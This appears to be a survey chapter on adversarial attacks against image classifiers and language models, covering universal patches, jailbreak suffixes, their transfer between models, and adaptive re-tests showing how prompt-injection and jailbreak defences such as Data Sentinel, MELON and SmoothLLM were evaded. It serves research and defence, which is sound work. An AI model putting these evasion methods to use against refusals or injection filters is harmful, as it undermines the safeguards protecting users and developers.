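| Networks tested | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Attacker's label produced |
|---|---|---|---|
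| Three used to make the patches | 56.2–69.7% | 9.4–28.9% | 25.6–61.0% |
| Three standard networks not used | 69.6–73.7% | 41.2–54.1% | 1.7–10.6% |
| Three trained to resist attacks | 53.5–64.1% | 38.5–49.5% | 0.3–0.5% |

On networks that weren't used to make them, the patches still caused many errors but rarely the intended one. A vandal who wants a camera to misread signs can therefore use a stored patch, but someone who needs a particular misreading probably has to know the network. The researchers examined fifteen networks in detail. The best of these was trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, and its accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 77.4%.

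Such a result does not measure the fixed-transformation risk, which assumes an attacker who has studied the network. Pintor and colleagues describe their collection as a quick first check and say that attacking the target directly gives a more accurate estimate. In the experiments with chosen labels, not knowing the network reduced the attacker's success far more than not seeing the image did.

Universal perturbations transfer better to other networks, partly because they can change every pixel and are usually designed to cause any wrong label rather than a specific one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' patterns fooled other networks on between 39% and 74% of images. Methods have improved since. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that, before each update of the pattern, slightly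 adjusts a copy of the network and the training photographs to make the network more confident in its original labels. The pattern then has to overcome that extra confidence.

With the same size limit as in 2016, their patterns fooled five networks on 95.9% of images on average, compared with 82.5% for the original method. Transfer between different networks was still weaker, with success averaging about 64% over all pairs and ranging from 39% to 96%. The highest figures were for two closely related VGG networks.

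The largest improvement came when the attacker had little data. With only 500 training photographs, the new method fooled the network it was built on for 92% of images on average, compared with 27% for the original algorithm. Part of this gap may come from how Zhang and colleagues ran the original algorithm. With 10,000 photographs, their run reached 55.0% on GoogLeNet, while its inventors reported 78.9%. Even so, an attacker in 2025 needed far fewer sample images than the early experiments suggested.

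### What pasted patches leave out

All these experiments alter the pixels of a stored image file, so the patch reaches the network in exactly the colours its maker chose, without blur, glare or loss in printing. It also has the intended size, even in Pintor and colleagues' tests, which vary its angle and position.

Digital tests probably overstate the advantage of seeing the input more than they overstate the power of a fixed patch. The attacker in the last row of the PatchMap table tests thousands of positions on the same photograph, then places the patch to within two pixels. A person holding a printed sheet can't do this, and the next frame from a moving camera would require a different position.

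The experimenters chose to limit the patch to 5% of the image, but a real attacker could print a larger one. A low success rate in a digital test with that limit is therefore weak evidence of how a patch that fills a quarter of the view would perform.

### Training against universal perturbations

A defender worried mainly about fixed attacks could train a network to resist only those. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network with ten precomputed perturbations for five more passes through the data. The retrained network resisted the perturbations it had seen, but a new one computed for it still changed the labels of 76.2% of images, compared with 93.7% before retraining.

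Sun and colleagues noticed that a universal perturbation concentrates the activity in a network's later layers on a few features, which then dominate the decision. Their method alters clean photographs to produce the same concentration and trains the network to classify them correctly, without preparing for particular patterns. It needs at most 5% of the original training data. On seven networks, it reduced the average rate at which existing perturbations produced the attacker's label from 79.4% to 2.8%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points.

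Those perturbations were made for the networks before the repair. When Sun and colleagues computed new ones for six of the repaired networks, the success rate averaged 23.6% and reached 40.9% on one of them. This is a real improvement on the 81.3% that the same attack achieved on the original six, but more than eight times the headline figure of 2.8%. In terms of the earlier table of attackers, both figures describe a fixed attacker, but only the 23.6% describes one who knows the defence.

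Sun and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows how the defence works and designs perturbations that avoid the telltale concentration. These succeeded on less than 1% of images on the repaired network, but the attacker had optimised them on the original network, without access to the repaired one, so the result doesn't show that knowing the defence is useless. The simpler attack, with full access to the repaired network, succeeded 11.5% of the time. An attack that combined knowledge of the defence with access to the repaired network would be a harder test than either.

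The defence is also weaker when the attacker will accept any wrong label. Existing perturbations of this kind still changed 30.0% of labels after the repair, down from 90.7%. On the network where the researchers tested larger perturbations, raising the size limit 50% above the one used in the repair increased the success rate from 0.2% to 11.5%.

Sun and colleagues don't test such a network against attacks made for each image, and they leave other types of attack to future work. Resistance to universal perturbations doesn't guarantee resistance to per-image attacks, because the fixed-transformation risk is only a lower bound on the pointwise robust risk. The reverse does hold when both attackers choose from the same set of changes. For example, when they trained networks with TRADES, an established method that prepares a network for small changes made separately for each image, universal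 perturbations succeeded only 2.2% of the time, but accuracy on clean images fell by 11 percentage points. Training against universal perturbations alone is attractive because it reduces accuracy much less.

### From filters to certified masks

Patches seem easier to defend against than perturbations because they are visible and confined to one place, so early defences tried to find and remove them before the image reached the network. One defence blanked out small regions with an unusually strong influence on the output, and another smoothed regions where brightness changed abruptly. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2020) showed that white-box attackers could easily break such filters by accounting for them while optimising the patch. The filters relied on features of existing patches that a patch did not need in order to work.

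A certified defence avoids this problem because it comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output on a given input. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) provides such a proof by hiding parts of the picture. The defender chooses a set of masks so that, wherever a patch of the permitted size may be, at least one mask covers it completely. The procedure then has two rounds:

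1. Classify the image under each mask separately. If all the answers agree, output that answer.
2. If they disagree, return to each mask that gave a minority answer and add every mask in turn as a second one. If the minority answer survives every addition, output it. If no minority answer survives, output the majority answer.

Suppose that the network classifies the clean photograph correctly under each mask alone and under each pair of masks. An attacker adds a patch, and some mask $m$ covers it. With $m$ applied, the attacked and clean photographs are identical, so the network answers correctly. If the network gives the same answer under every mask, that answer must be correct.

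If the first-round answers disagree, any wrong minority answer fails in the second round, because adding the mask $m$ hides the patch and restores the correct answer. A correct majority answer is then chosen because every minority answer has failed. A correct minority answer passes the second round because the network is right under $m$ combined with any second mask.

The proof doesn't depend on what the patch looks like or when the attacker chose it, so it holds against an input-adaptive attacker who knows the defence and picks the worst content and position for each image. The certified accuracy is the share of test photographs that meet the condition, and the pointwise robust risk for these patches is at most 100% minus that share.

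*PatchCleanser* classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly and reached a certified accuracy of 62.1% against one square patch covering up to 2% of the image. The pointwise robust risk on the test photographs was therefore at most 37.9%. That bound includes the 16.1% of photographs that the defence misclassified even without a patch. It classified the other 21.8% correctly when they were clean, but could not rule out a successful attack on them.

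Many photographs don't qualify because the masks must be much larger than the patch. In an image 224 pixels wide, a patch covering 2% of the image is about 32 pixels wide. To cover every possible position with a six-by-six grid of masks, each mask must be about 64 pixels wide and cover 8% of the image. The network must recognise the object with any two of these squares blanked out, which can hide up to 16% of the image. A finer grid allows smaller masks but requires more of them.

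The masks also add computing time. With 36 masks, the defence classifies each image 36 times if all the answers agree, and more if they don't. Checking whether a labelled photograph meets the condition takes 666 classifications, one for each mask and one for each pair of masks. That is manageable in a laboratory test, but even 36 classifications per frame may be too slow for a camera that has to react in real time.

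The guarantee also applies only within the stated limit, so it doesn't cover two separate patches, a sticker on the lens or a faint perturbation of the whole image. Even the 40-by-40-pixel patches that Croce and colleagues made for individual images are too large, at 3.2% of the picture.

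## Laboratory experiments on universal suffixes

Tests of universal suffixes work much like the patch experiments. Researchers take a chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests, add a suffix to each request in a test set, and count how often the chatbot complies. An attacker can search for a separate suffix for each request, which makes the attack input-adaptive, or use one suffix for all. The difference between the two success rates indicates how much the attacker gains by seeing the request first.

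### Three meanings of "universal"

A suffix may be universal across prompts (it works on many different requests to the same model), across models (it also works on models its maker did not use to build it), or across defences (it keeps working after the developer retrains the model or adds a filter).

The fixed-transformation risk measures only universality across prompts. Changing the model or adding a filter changes the classifier $h$, and each classifier has its own risk. Montasser and colleagues take their example of an attack prompt from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). In that title, "universal" refers to prompts and "transferable" refers to models.

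### From triggers to suffixes

Wallace and colleagues tested their triggers in 2019 on models with narrower tasks than a chatbot's. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where it does, triggers reduced accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. An attacker who saw each pair before choosing a trigger could therefore have reduced accuracy by at most another 0.55 percentage points. In a reading-comprehension test, triggers made the model give the attacker's chosen answer to 72% of "why" questions. The triggers also worked on other models in every task the researchers tried.

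Zou and colleagues adapted the approach to chatbots that refuse harmful requests. With white-box access to a model, they fitted one suffix to 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. In a separate experiment, they fitted a new suffix to each of 100 requests. They counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply.

| Model | New suffix for each request | One suffix, on the 25 requests used to fit it | One suffix, on 100 held-out requests |
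|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56% | 88% | 84% |

On Vicuna, an open model with weak safety training, an attacker gained almost nothing by seeing the request before choosing a suffix. On Llama 2, the single suffix succeeded 28 percentage points more often than the individually fitted ones, so the search for individual suffixes must have missed many that would have worked. The two experiments used different requests, and only 100 in each, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

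### One suffix for each prompt or one for all

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *HarmBench*, a standard test of attacks on language models. They ran Zou and colleagues' search method on 19 open models in three ways, fitting a suffix to each request, to many requests on the target model, or to many requests on four models at once (two sizes each of Llama 2 and Vicuna). They also sent the requests with no suffix. The table averages their per-model results on the test requests.

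| Attack | All 19 models | Three Llama 2 models | Two Vicuna models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 29.5% | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| A suffix for each request | 54.2% | 33.8% | 65.8% |
| One suffix for many requests, fitted on the target | 44.9% | 14.5% | 60.8% |
| One suffix for many requests, fitted on four models | 45.4% | 19.2% | 58.0% |

Averaged over all 19 models, fitting a suffix to each request raised the success rate about nine percentage points more than using a universal suffix fitted on the target model. Even without a suffix, the models complied with 29.5% of the requests, because several had received little or no safety training. Individual suffixes added 24.7 points to that baseline and universal ones added 15.4, a little over 60% as much.

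Tailoring the suffix to each request helped much more on the Llama 2 models, which had undergone extensive safety training. On the largest, individual suffixes succeeded 39.1% of the time and universal ones 10.9%. Models with weak safety training may have so many weaknesses that a single suffix works for nearly every request, but three models from one family are too few to establish this.

These figures only approximate the two risks. When a method produces several test prompts for a request, *HarmBench* averages their success, whereas the fixed-transformation risk depends only on the best suffix. The search for individual suffixes also failed again to find the best ones. On Orca 2 7B, it succeeded on 45.6% of requests, while the suffixes fitted on four other models succeeded on 59.7%. The true advantage of seeing the request could therefore be larger or smaller than nine points.

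The individual attack also takes much more computing time. Mazeika and colleagues report that fitting one suffix on a 7-billion-parameter model takes 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, or about 33 hours for 100 requests.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) also reports comparable success rates for universal suffixes and suffixes fitted to single requests. It uses a different search method to fit one suffix to 50 requests from each of its test collections. *SALSA* (2026) draws varied suffixes from a learned distribution without using the request, and these work on a wide range of requests and models. According to the paper, they can expose weaknesses that optimising for a specific request misses. If so, the two kinds of attack may have similar success rates because current searches fail to exploit knowledge of the request, not because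 that knowledge gives little advantage.

### Transfer to other models

Zou and colleagues also tested their suffixes on commercial chatbots whose parameters they did not have. They fitted a suffix on four open models, two Vicuna and two Guanaco, and tried it on 388 requests. It succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5, 29.1% to GPT-4, 37.6% to Claude 1, 36.1% to PaLM-2 and 1.8% to Claude 2. Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of requests, GPT-4 with 8.0% and the others with none. The researchers suggest that the suffixes transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT's answers.

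*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024) reports tests of transfer among 13 open models. Meade, Patel and Reddy used Zou and colleagues' search method and combinations of source models, and made three suffixes for each combination. For each target, they measured how much the suffix raised the share of harmful answers compared with sending the request alone. The average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Some suffixes transferred to other models, such as MPT-7B-Chat. Since the tests used the same requests that the suffixes were fitted on, unfamiliar requests cannot explain the failures.

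The resistant models were trained with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Suffixes built on one of them did not reliably transfer even within the same family, for example from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to the 13-billion-parameter version. Suffixes built on the target model itself often failed too. On the 13-billion-parameter model, three such suffixes raised the share of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average.

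Other models had learned to refuse only by imitating sample answers, yet they could look just as safe in ordinary tests. One gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests, averaged over five collections, but suffixes quickly overcame its training. Meade and colleagues tried the suffixes for four such models on 25 requests they had not used for fitting, and the effect was even larger than on the original 25. The suffixes also worked on collections covering other subjects, including hate speech and controversial topics, though the effect was weaker on one collection. Attacks on these models were therefore universal across prompts, although this kind of attack was not universal across models.

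Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. *HarmBench* also found little transfer to GPT-4. A version from June 2023 complied with 22.5% of requests when Mazeika and colleagues added suffixes fitted on four other models, and with 20.9% when they added nothing. Zephyr 7B, an open model without safety training, complied less often with these suffixes than without them (60.9% compared with 67.8%). A success rate reported without a baseline can therefore overstate a suffix's effect by including answers that the model would have given anyway.

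Meade and colleagues found that the search does not reliably produce a transferable suffix for the resistant models, but they do not claim that none exists. A guarantee has to hold against the best suffix, however rarely a search finds it, so Zou and colleagues' single suffix with 84% success on Llama-2-7B-Chat is more informative for a guarantee than an average over several runs that includes failed ones. The average is more informative about what an ordinary attacker can expect from one attempt at building a suffix.

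Suffixes that work across defences are harder still to find. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to refuse while repeatedly attacking it with the same search method. Suffixes fitted on four other models never succeeded against it, and new ones fitted to each request on the defended model itself succeeded 6.3% of the time. The training protected the model much less against rewording. When a second language model rewrote each request and used the replies to revise its attempts, one such method succeeded 47.8% of the time and another 61.9%.

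### Why one suffix works on many prompts

*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) proposed an early explanation based on experiments with GPT-2. The model's internal representation of a trigger was close to its representations of the text the attacker wanted and of other text with a similar meaning. The paper hypothesizes that the model treats an apparently meaningless trigger as meaningful text and continues from it.

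Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied a much larger set of suffixes on Gemma2-2B, a small chatbot. They fitted each of 1,200 suffixes to a single request and then tried it on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. A suffix fitted to only one request can therefore still be fairly universal.

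To explain the differences, Ben-Tov and colleagues looked at attention, the operation by which a language model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. Chat software inserts a few marker tokens between the user's text and the model's reply. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to these markers in 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all of the attacks failed. Most failed even when the researchers also supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, so the suffix does more than get the model to begin its reply with agreement.

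They also ran the reverse test on 300 pairs of attacks, each with one successful and one failed attack on the same request. When they copied the attention outputs at the markers from the successful run into the failed one, the model usually complied. The suffix therefore has most of its effect just before the reply begins.

The experiments next measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the attention output at the last marker, with the contributions adding up to 1. The fitted suffixes contributed about 1.5 times as much as other text in the same place, including formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers they accounted for nearly all of the output, and the request contributed almost nothing. The suffixes that worked on the most requests also had the largest contributions.

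This would explain universality across prompts, since the choice of request matters less if the request has little influence at the point where the model starts its reply. The correlation alone does not prove that a large contribution makes a suffix universal, but when Ben-Tov and colleagues suppressed the effect inside the model, the attack's success fell by at least half. They did most of the analysis on one model with 2 billion parameters, with further checks on two others of 1.5 and 8 billion, and used only one search method.

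*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) relates a suffix's success to the "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity associated with refusing. Across models, how far the suffix moved that activity away from refusal predicted success better than the suffix's other properties did. For some models, how closely the request itself matched the pattern also mattered. Some requests may therefore resist most suffixes, and an attacker who tries one suffix after another would keep failing on them.

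### Trying several suffixes on one prompt

Zou and colleagues measured what an attacker gains from such repeated tries. They joined three suffixes together to make a fourth, then tried the four on each of 388 requests until one worked or none remained. The result estimates the pointwise robust risk for an attacker limited to these suffixes. The last column of the table gives the minimum rate to expect if successes were independent. It is a minimum because the published results include separate rates for only three of the four suffixes.

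| Model | Best single suffix | At least one of four works | Expected if independent (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.6% | 86.6% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4 | 34.5% | 46.9% | 64.8% |
| Claude 1 | 38.4% | 47.9% | 62.6% |
| Claude 2 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 36.1% | 66.0% | 62.6% |

The bound for $N$ fixed attacks would allow the best rate to grow fourfold. On the GPT and Claude models, the rate grew by less than 40%, which is also less than it would have grown if the suffixes had succeeded independently. This is partly because the fourth suffix contains the other three, so it will often work on the same requests.

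For Claude 2, the percentages correspond to small counts out of 388 requests. One suffix worked on 7 requests, the joined one on 5, and the other two on none. At least one suffix worked on 8 requests, so both successful suffixes worked on 4 of them.

PaLM-2 shows a larger increase, but its answers varied at random, so the researchers checked eight answers per prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. The 36.1% rate therefore includes up to eight tries with one suffix, and the 66.0% rate includes up to 32 tries. The bound for $N$ attacks also applies to random answers, so if at least one of eight answers complies on 36.1% of requests, a single answer must comply at least 4.5% of the time on average. That average could be as high as 36.1% if all eight answers comply whenever one does.

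An attacker who can see which requests still fail may do better by changing the request than by trying another suffix. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that GPT-3.5 still refused, and nearly all the reworded requests succeeded. This attack used the suffixes as a starting point but adapted the rest of each prompt to the request.

### Judges, test prompts and model versions

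The rates also depend on the judge. Early work, including Zou and colleagues', often used a judge that only looks for typical refusal phrases. When Mazeika and colleagues gave such a judge random harmless paragraphs, it labelled only 28.2% of them correctly. Llama Guard, which Meade and colleagues used as their judge, correctly labelled 99.0% of these paragraphs but only 50.8% of replies that began with a refusal and then complied. It may therefore have missed some successful attacks.

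Mazeika and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, so differences of one or two percentage points between attacks mean little. They also found that success rates from a phrase-based judge can change by up to 30% depending on how many tokens the model may write. They allowed 512 tokens, while Meade and colleagues allowed 64. Neither group required a compliant answer to be correct or useful, so the rates measure how often models fail to refuse, not how much harm the answers could do.

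Held-out requests can also be too similar to the ones used for fitting. Zou and colleagues drew both from AdvBench, their collection of 500 harmful requests. Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours in it, and Meade and colleagues note that 25 of the 500 requests mention bombs. Success on the 100 held-out requests thus partly measures success on rewordings of the 25 used for fitting. Meade and colleagues' tests on other subjects are stronger evidence of universality across prompts, but all their requests were of similar length, and they warn that suffixes may work less well after longer ones.

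Results on commercial systems also go out of date quickly. Meade and colleagues give little weight to their own results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because OpenAI may have changed the models in response to published suffixes or added filters. Zou and colleagues had tested the March 2023 versions of these models. Less than a year later, Mazeika and colleagues left those versions out of *HarmBench* because OpenAI did not guarantee that they would remain available after June 2024.

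## Defences re-tested by attackers who know them

Most of the chatbots in the suffix experiments had no protection beyond their training to refuse. Developers often add more, such as warnings in the prompt, further training or a filter in front of the model, and then report that known attacks rarely succeed. Their results cover only the attacks they tried. In a re-test, researchers keep a published defence's benchmark and threat model but replace the original attack with one designed for that defence.

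### How a re-test works

Tramèr and colleagues tested image defences by first reading each paper and its source code for reasons the defence might fail. They then chose a score that rises as an altered image comes closer to fooling the defended model, searched for images with high scores, and revised the score or the search after each failed attack.

Researchers who re-test a defence keep its threat model so that their results apply to the original claim. An attacker allowed to make larger changes could break almost any image defence, but that would not contradict a claim of protection against small changes only.

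A tester who runs several attacks can report either the accuracy under the most damaging one or the share of images that withstand all of them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends the second figure, which corresponds to the pointwise robust risk rather than the fixed-transformation risk.

A re-test that uses the same benchmark inherits its flaws. Rando and colleagues describe a defence that runs the benchmark's own judge on every reply and withholds any that the judge classifies as harmful. This defence would get a perfect score even if the judge missed very harmful replies.

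### The record for image classifiers

In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. All nine were presented, without proof, as able to withstand white-box attackers. Standard attacks on images follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels most increases the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient missing, wrong or random, so these attacks stalled even though images that would fool the classifier still existed. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

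One of the seven defences resized and padded every image at random before classifying it. Its developers found that the classifier still labelled 32.8% of images correctly under their strongest attack, and they dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. The re-test used expectation over transformation, the same method that produced the toy turtle. It averaged the gradient over the random choices and reduced the accuracy to zero.

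The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. One kept 47% accuracy on small images under attack. Another defence, which combined adversarial training with a new way of encoding pixels, had a reported accuracy of 80% but kept only 30% in the re-test, so the network would have done better with adversarial training alone. The developers had trained the network on a weak attack, and it did not resist a stronger one.

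Developers responded by testing their defences against attacks designed for them. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers that included such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defences and circumvented all of them. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known tools, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate such tests.

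The attacker may not need to know the exact defence. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied defences that add noise to an image or compress it. They designed attacks against one kind of noise and tried them on five other such defences. Accuracy fell from over 91% to between 3% and 39%, so keeping the details secret would have helped these defences only a little.

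In most of these re-tests, the new attacker was allowed the same changes as the original one, and both chose a change for each image. The pointwise robust risk was already high, but the original tests failed to detect it. Little has changed since for image classifiers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists adversarial training and certified smoothing as the defences that withstand adaptive tests. It adds that the protection from adversarial training does not carry over to other kinds of attack, and that the proofs for smoothing usually cover only changes even smaller than imperceptible ones.

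### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, brought the method to language models. They argue that testing there had become worse than it was for images a decade earlier, because developers either replay stored prompts or run a general-purpose attack on a small budget. They re-tested twelve defences of four kinds:

- Prompting defences add instructions. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt optimised against known jailbreaks.
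- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model further on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate models that flag suspicious text.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and raises an alarm if the key does not come back. MELON runs an assistant a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the assistant takes the same action in both runs, planted text has probably caused it.

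The researchers consider both white-box and black-box attackers. They always assume the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether the defence can be broken, however much computation that takes. They use four kinds of search. The first follows gradients, which works less reliably on text than on images. The second uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, rewarding it for progress. The third is an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts. In the fourth, people search for attacks themselves.

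On jailbreaks, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. It also succeeded against StruQ in every case the researchers tried. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. In the re-test, the attacker evaded it every time and made the model do a different task from the user's, with over 80% accuracy.

The researchers tested most of the other defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles emails, bookings and messages that include text planted to divert it. Stored attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences, but the evolutionary search succeeded over 95% of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The table shows Nasr and colleagues' results for seven defences on two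 commercial models. The second column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed when not under attack.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Stored attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
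| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| Protect AI Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. A filter that blocks much of the legitimate text will also block some attacks. Loosening it enough for everyday use might remove the protection too.

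The stored attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so it could not be used to distinguish a useful defence from a useless one. The search's success rate on that model fell from 75% without a defence to 47% with Spotlighting. This suggests that prompting defences sometimes help, although Nasr and colleagues write that they add no robustness to an undefended model. The difference is large for a sample of 80 scenarios, but the researchers ran the search only once on each scenario and say that its results vary widely between runs.

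*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports a separate 2026 re-test on a small open model. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign also did well against stored attacks in this test, but attacks that learned from the defended system's responses succeeded up to 50% of the time.

### What the gap measures

Knowledge of the defence may not explain all of the jump from 1% to over 95%, because the two attacks also differ in other ways. The stored attack is one template for all scenarios, tried once. The search generates a new text for each scenario and has up to 800 tries, so it is input-adaptive and uses feedback even without knowledge of the defence.

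On undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search raised the success rate from 30% to 100%, although there was no defence to adapt to. The rise from 28% to 99% with Spotlighting in place is therefore little evidence of how well Spotlighting works, and mainly shows that one template is a weak attack. It is fairer to compare the search's success rate on the defended model with its rate on the undefended one, and for most of the defences in the table the difference is small.

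Tests of MELON give a more direct estimate of how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. On Llama 3.3, an open model, the search already succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker knew nothing about MELON. Knowing exactly how it worked raised that to 95%.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* describes a better-controlled design, which trains a separate attacker against each version of a model, defended or not. Nobody has yet added the comparison that would matter most for fixed attacks, in which the attacker studies the defence but must use the same text in every scenario. Without it, the AgentDojo figures can't show how much of the damage a fixed attacker could do.

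### A competition with over 500 people

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. The organisers did not tell participants which defences, if any, were in place, so participants could adapt to a defence only by watching the assistant's reasoning and actions after each attempt.

On 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try each scenario. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

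Most single attempts failed. With MELON protecting a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it. But if each submission had an independent 0.4% chance, an attacker who made 500 submissions would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether MELON is a good defence depends on whether one success is enough for the attacker.

The rates per submission are also unreliable for other reasons. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. This is probably because different people took part in the two challenges, or because participants had practised more by the time they reached the second, rather than because the filter helped them.

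### Filters for odd-looking text

A defence can do very well against a stored attack and fail against others if it relies on a feature that the stored attack happens to have. The suffixes that Zou and colleagues' search produces look like gibberish, for example. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that uses this. It measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$,

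$$\log(\text{perplexity})=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token after reading those before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Because the formula averages over the text, a long ordinary passage can mask a short odd one, so the researchers also checked each stretch of ten tokens separately.

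The basic filter let through at most 1% of the prompts with suffixes, and the version that checks short stretches of text let through none. The two filters also flagged 6% and 9% of ordinary prompts, respectively. Jain and colleagues consider that too many to reject outright and suggest using the filter to decide which prompts need a further check.

Jain and colleagues then adapted the attack to the filter by searching for suffixes that were both effective and fluent. The search did poorly at combining the two. In the most successful variant, the suffixes worked on 52% of requests without a filter, but only 32% of them passed the stricter filter. The researchers took this as a sign that defences might be stronger for text than for images, but warned that the result might only reflect the weakness of the search methods then available.

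Later attacks bore out the warning, as most have a language model write the text, which makes it fluent from the start. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* treats low perplexity as now a de facto requirement for attacks. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that strict filters stop some attacks but cannot stop natural-looking ones without a noticeable loss of usefulness. The filter removes improbable strings from the attacker's set of transformations and leaves all the fluent ones.

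### Random changes to the characters

The early suffixes are also fragile. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce its success rate to below 1%. Their defence makes $N$ copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each copy, and collects the model's replies. If more than half the replies comply with a harmful request, it returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the others.

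Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy. The defence then succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

which is the chance that the attack fails on at least half the copies. With ten copies and $\alpha=0.8$, this is 99.4%. With $\alpha=0.3$, it is only 15%, which is worse than using a single altered copy. The vote magnifies whatever tendency the copies have, so it protects the model only against attacks that random changes usually disable.

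To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of the suffix change. If so, the formula is a guarantee. But $k$ is a property of the attack rather than the model, so the defender cannot know it for a suffix that nobody has written yet. *PatchCleanser*'s proof assumes only a limit on the patch's size, whereas Robey and colleagues' proof assumes that the attacker has chosen a fragile attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic version of the certificate.

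Robey and colleagues report that *SmoothLLM* also resisted a version of Zou and colleagues' search adapted to attack it. Attacks that reword the whole request are a harder test, because their effect doesn't depend on an exact string of characters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* reports that character changes protect only moderately against such attacks and can garble ordinary requests so badly that the model no longer understands them.

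The table compares these failures with some of the earlier ones.

| Defence | What got through | Had its developers assumed too narrow a set? | Did choosing for each input help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing of images | Changes within the same limit, found by a better search | No | The original attacker could already do this |
| Perplexity filter | Fluent text | Yes | Not needed |
| Data Sentinel | A text optimised for its average success over many inputs | Yes | Not needed |
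| *SmoothLLM* | Some rewordings of the whole request | Yes | Probably |
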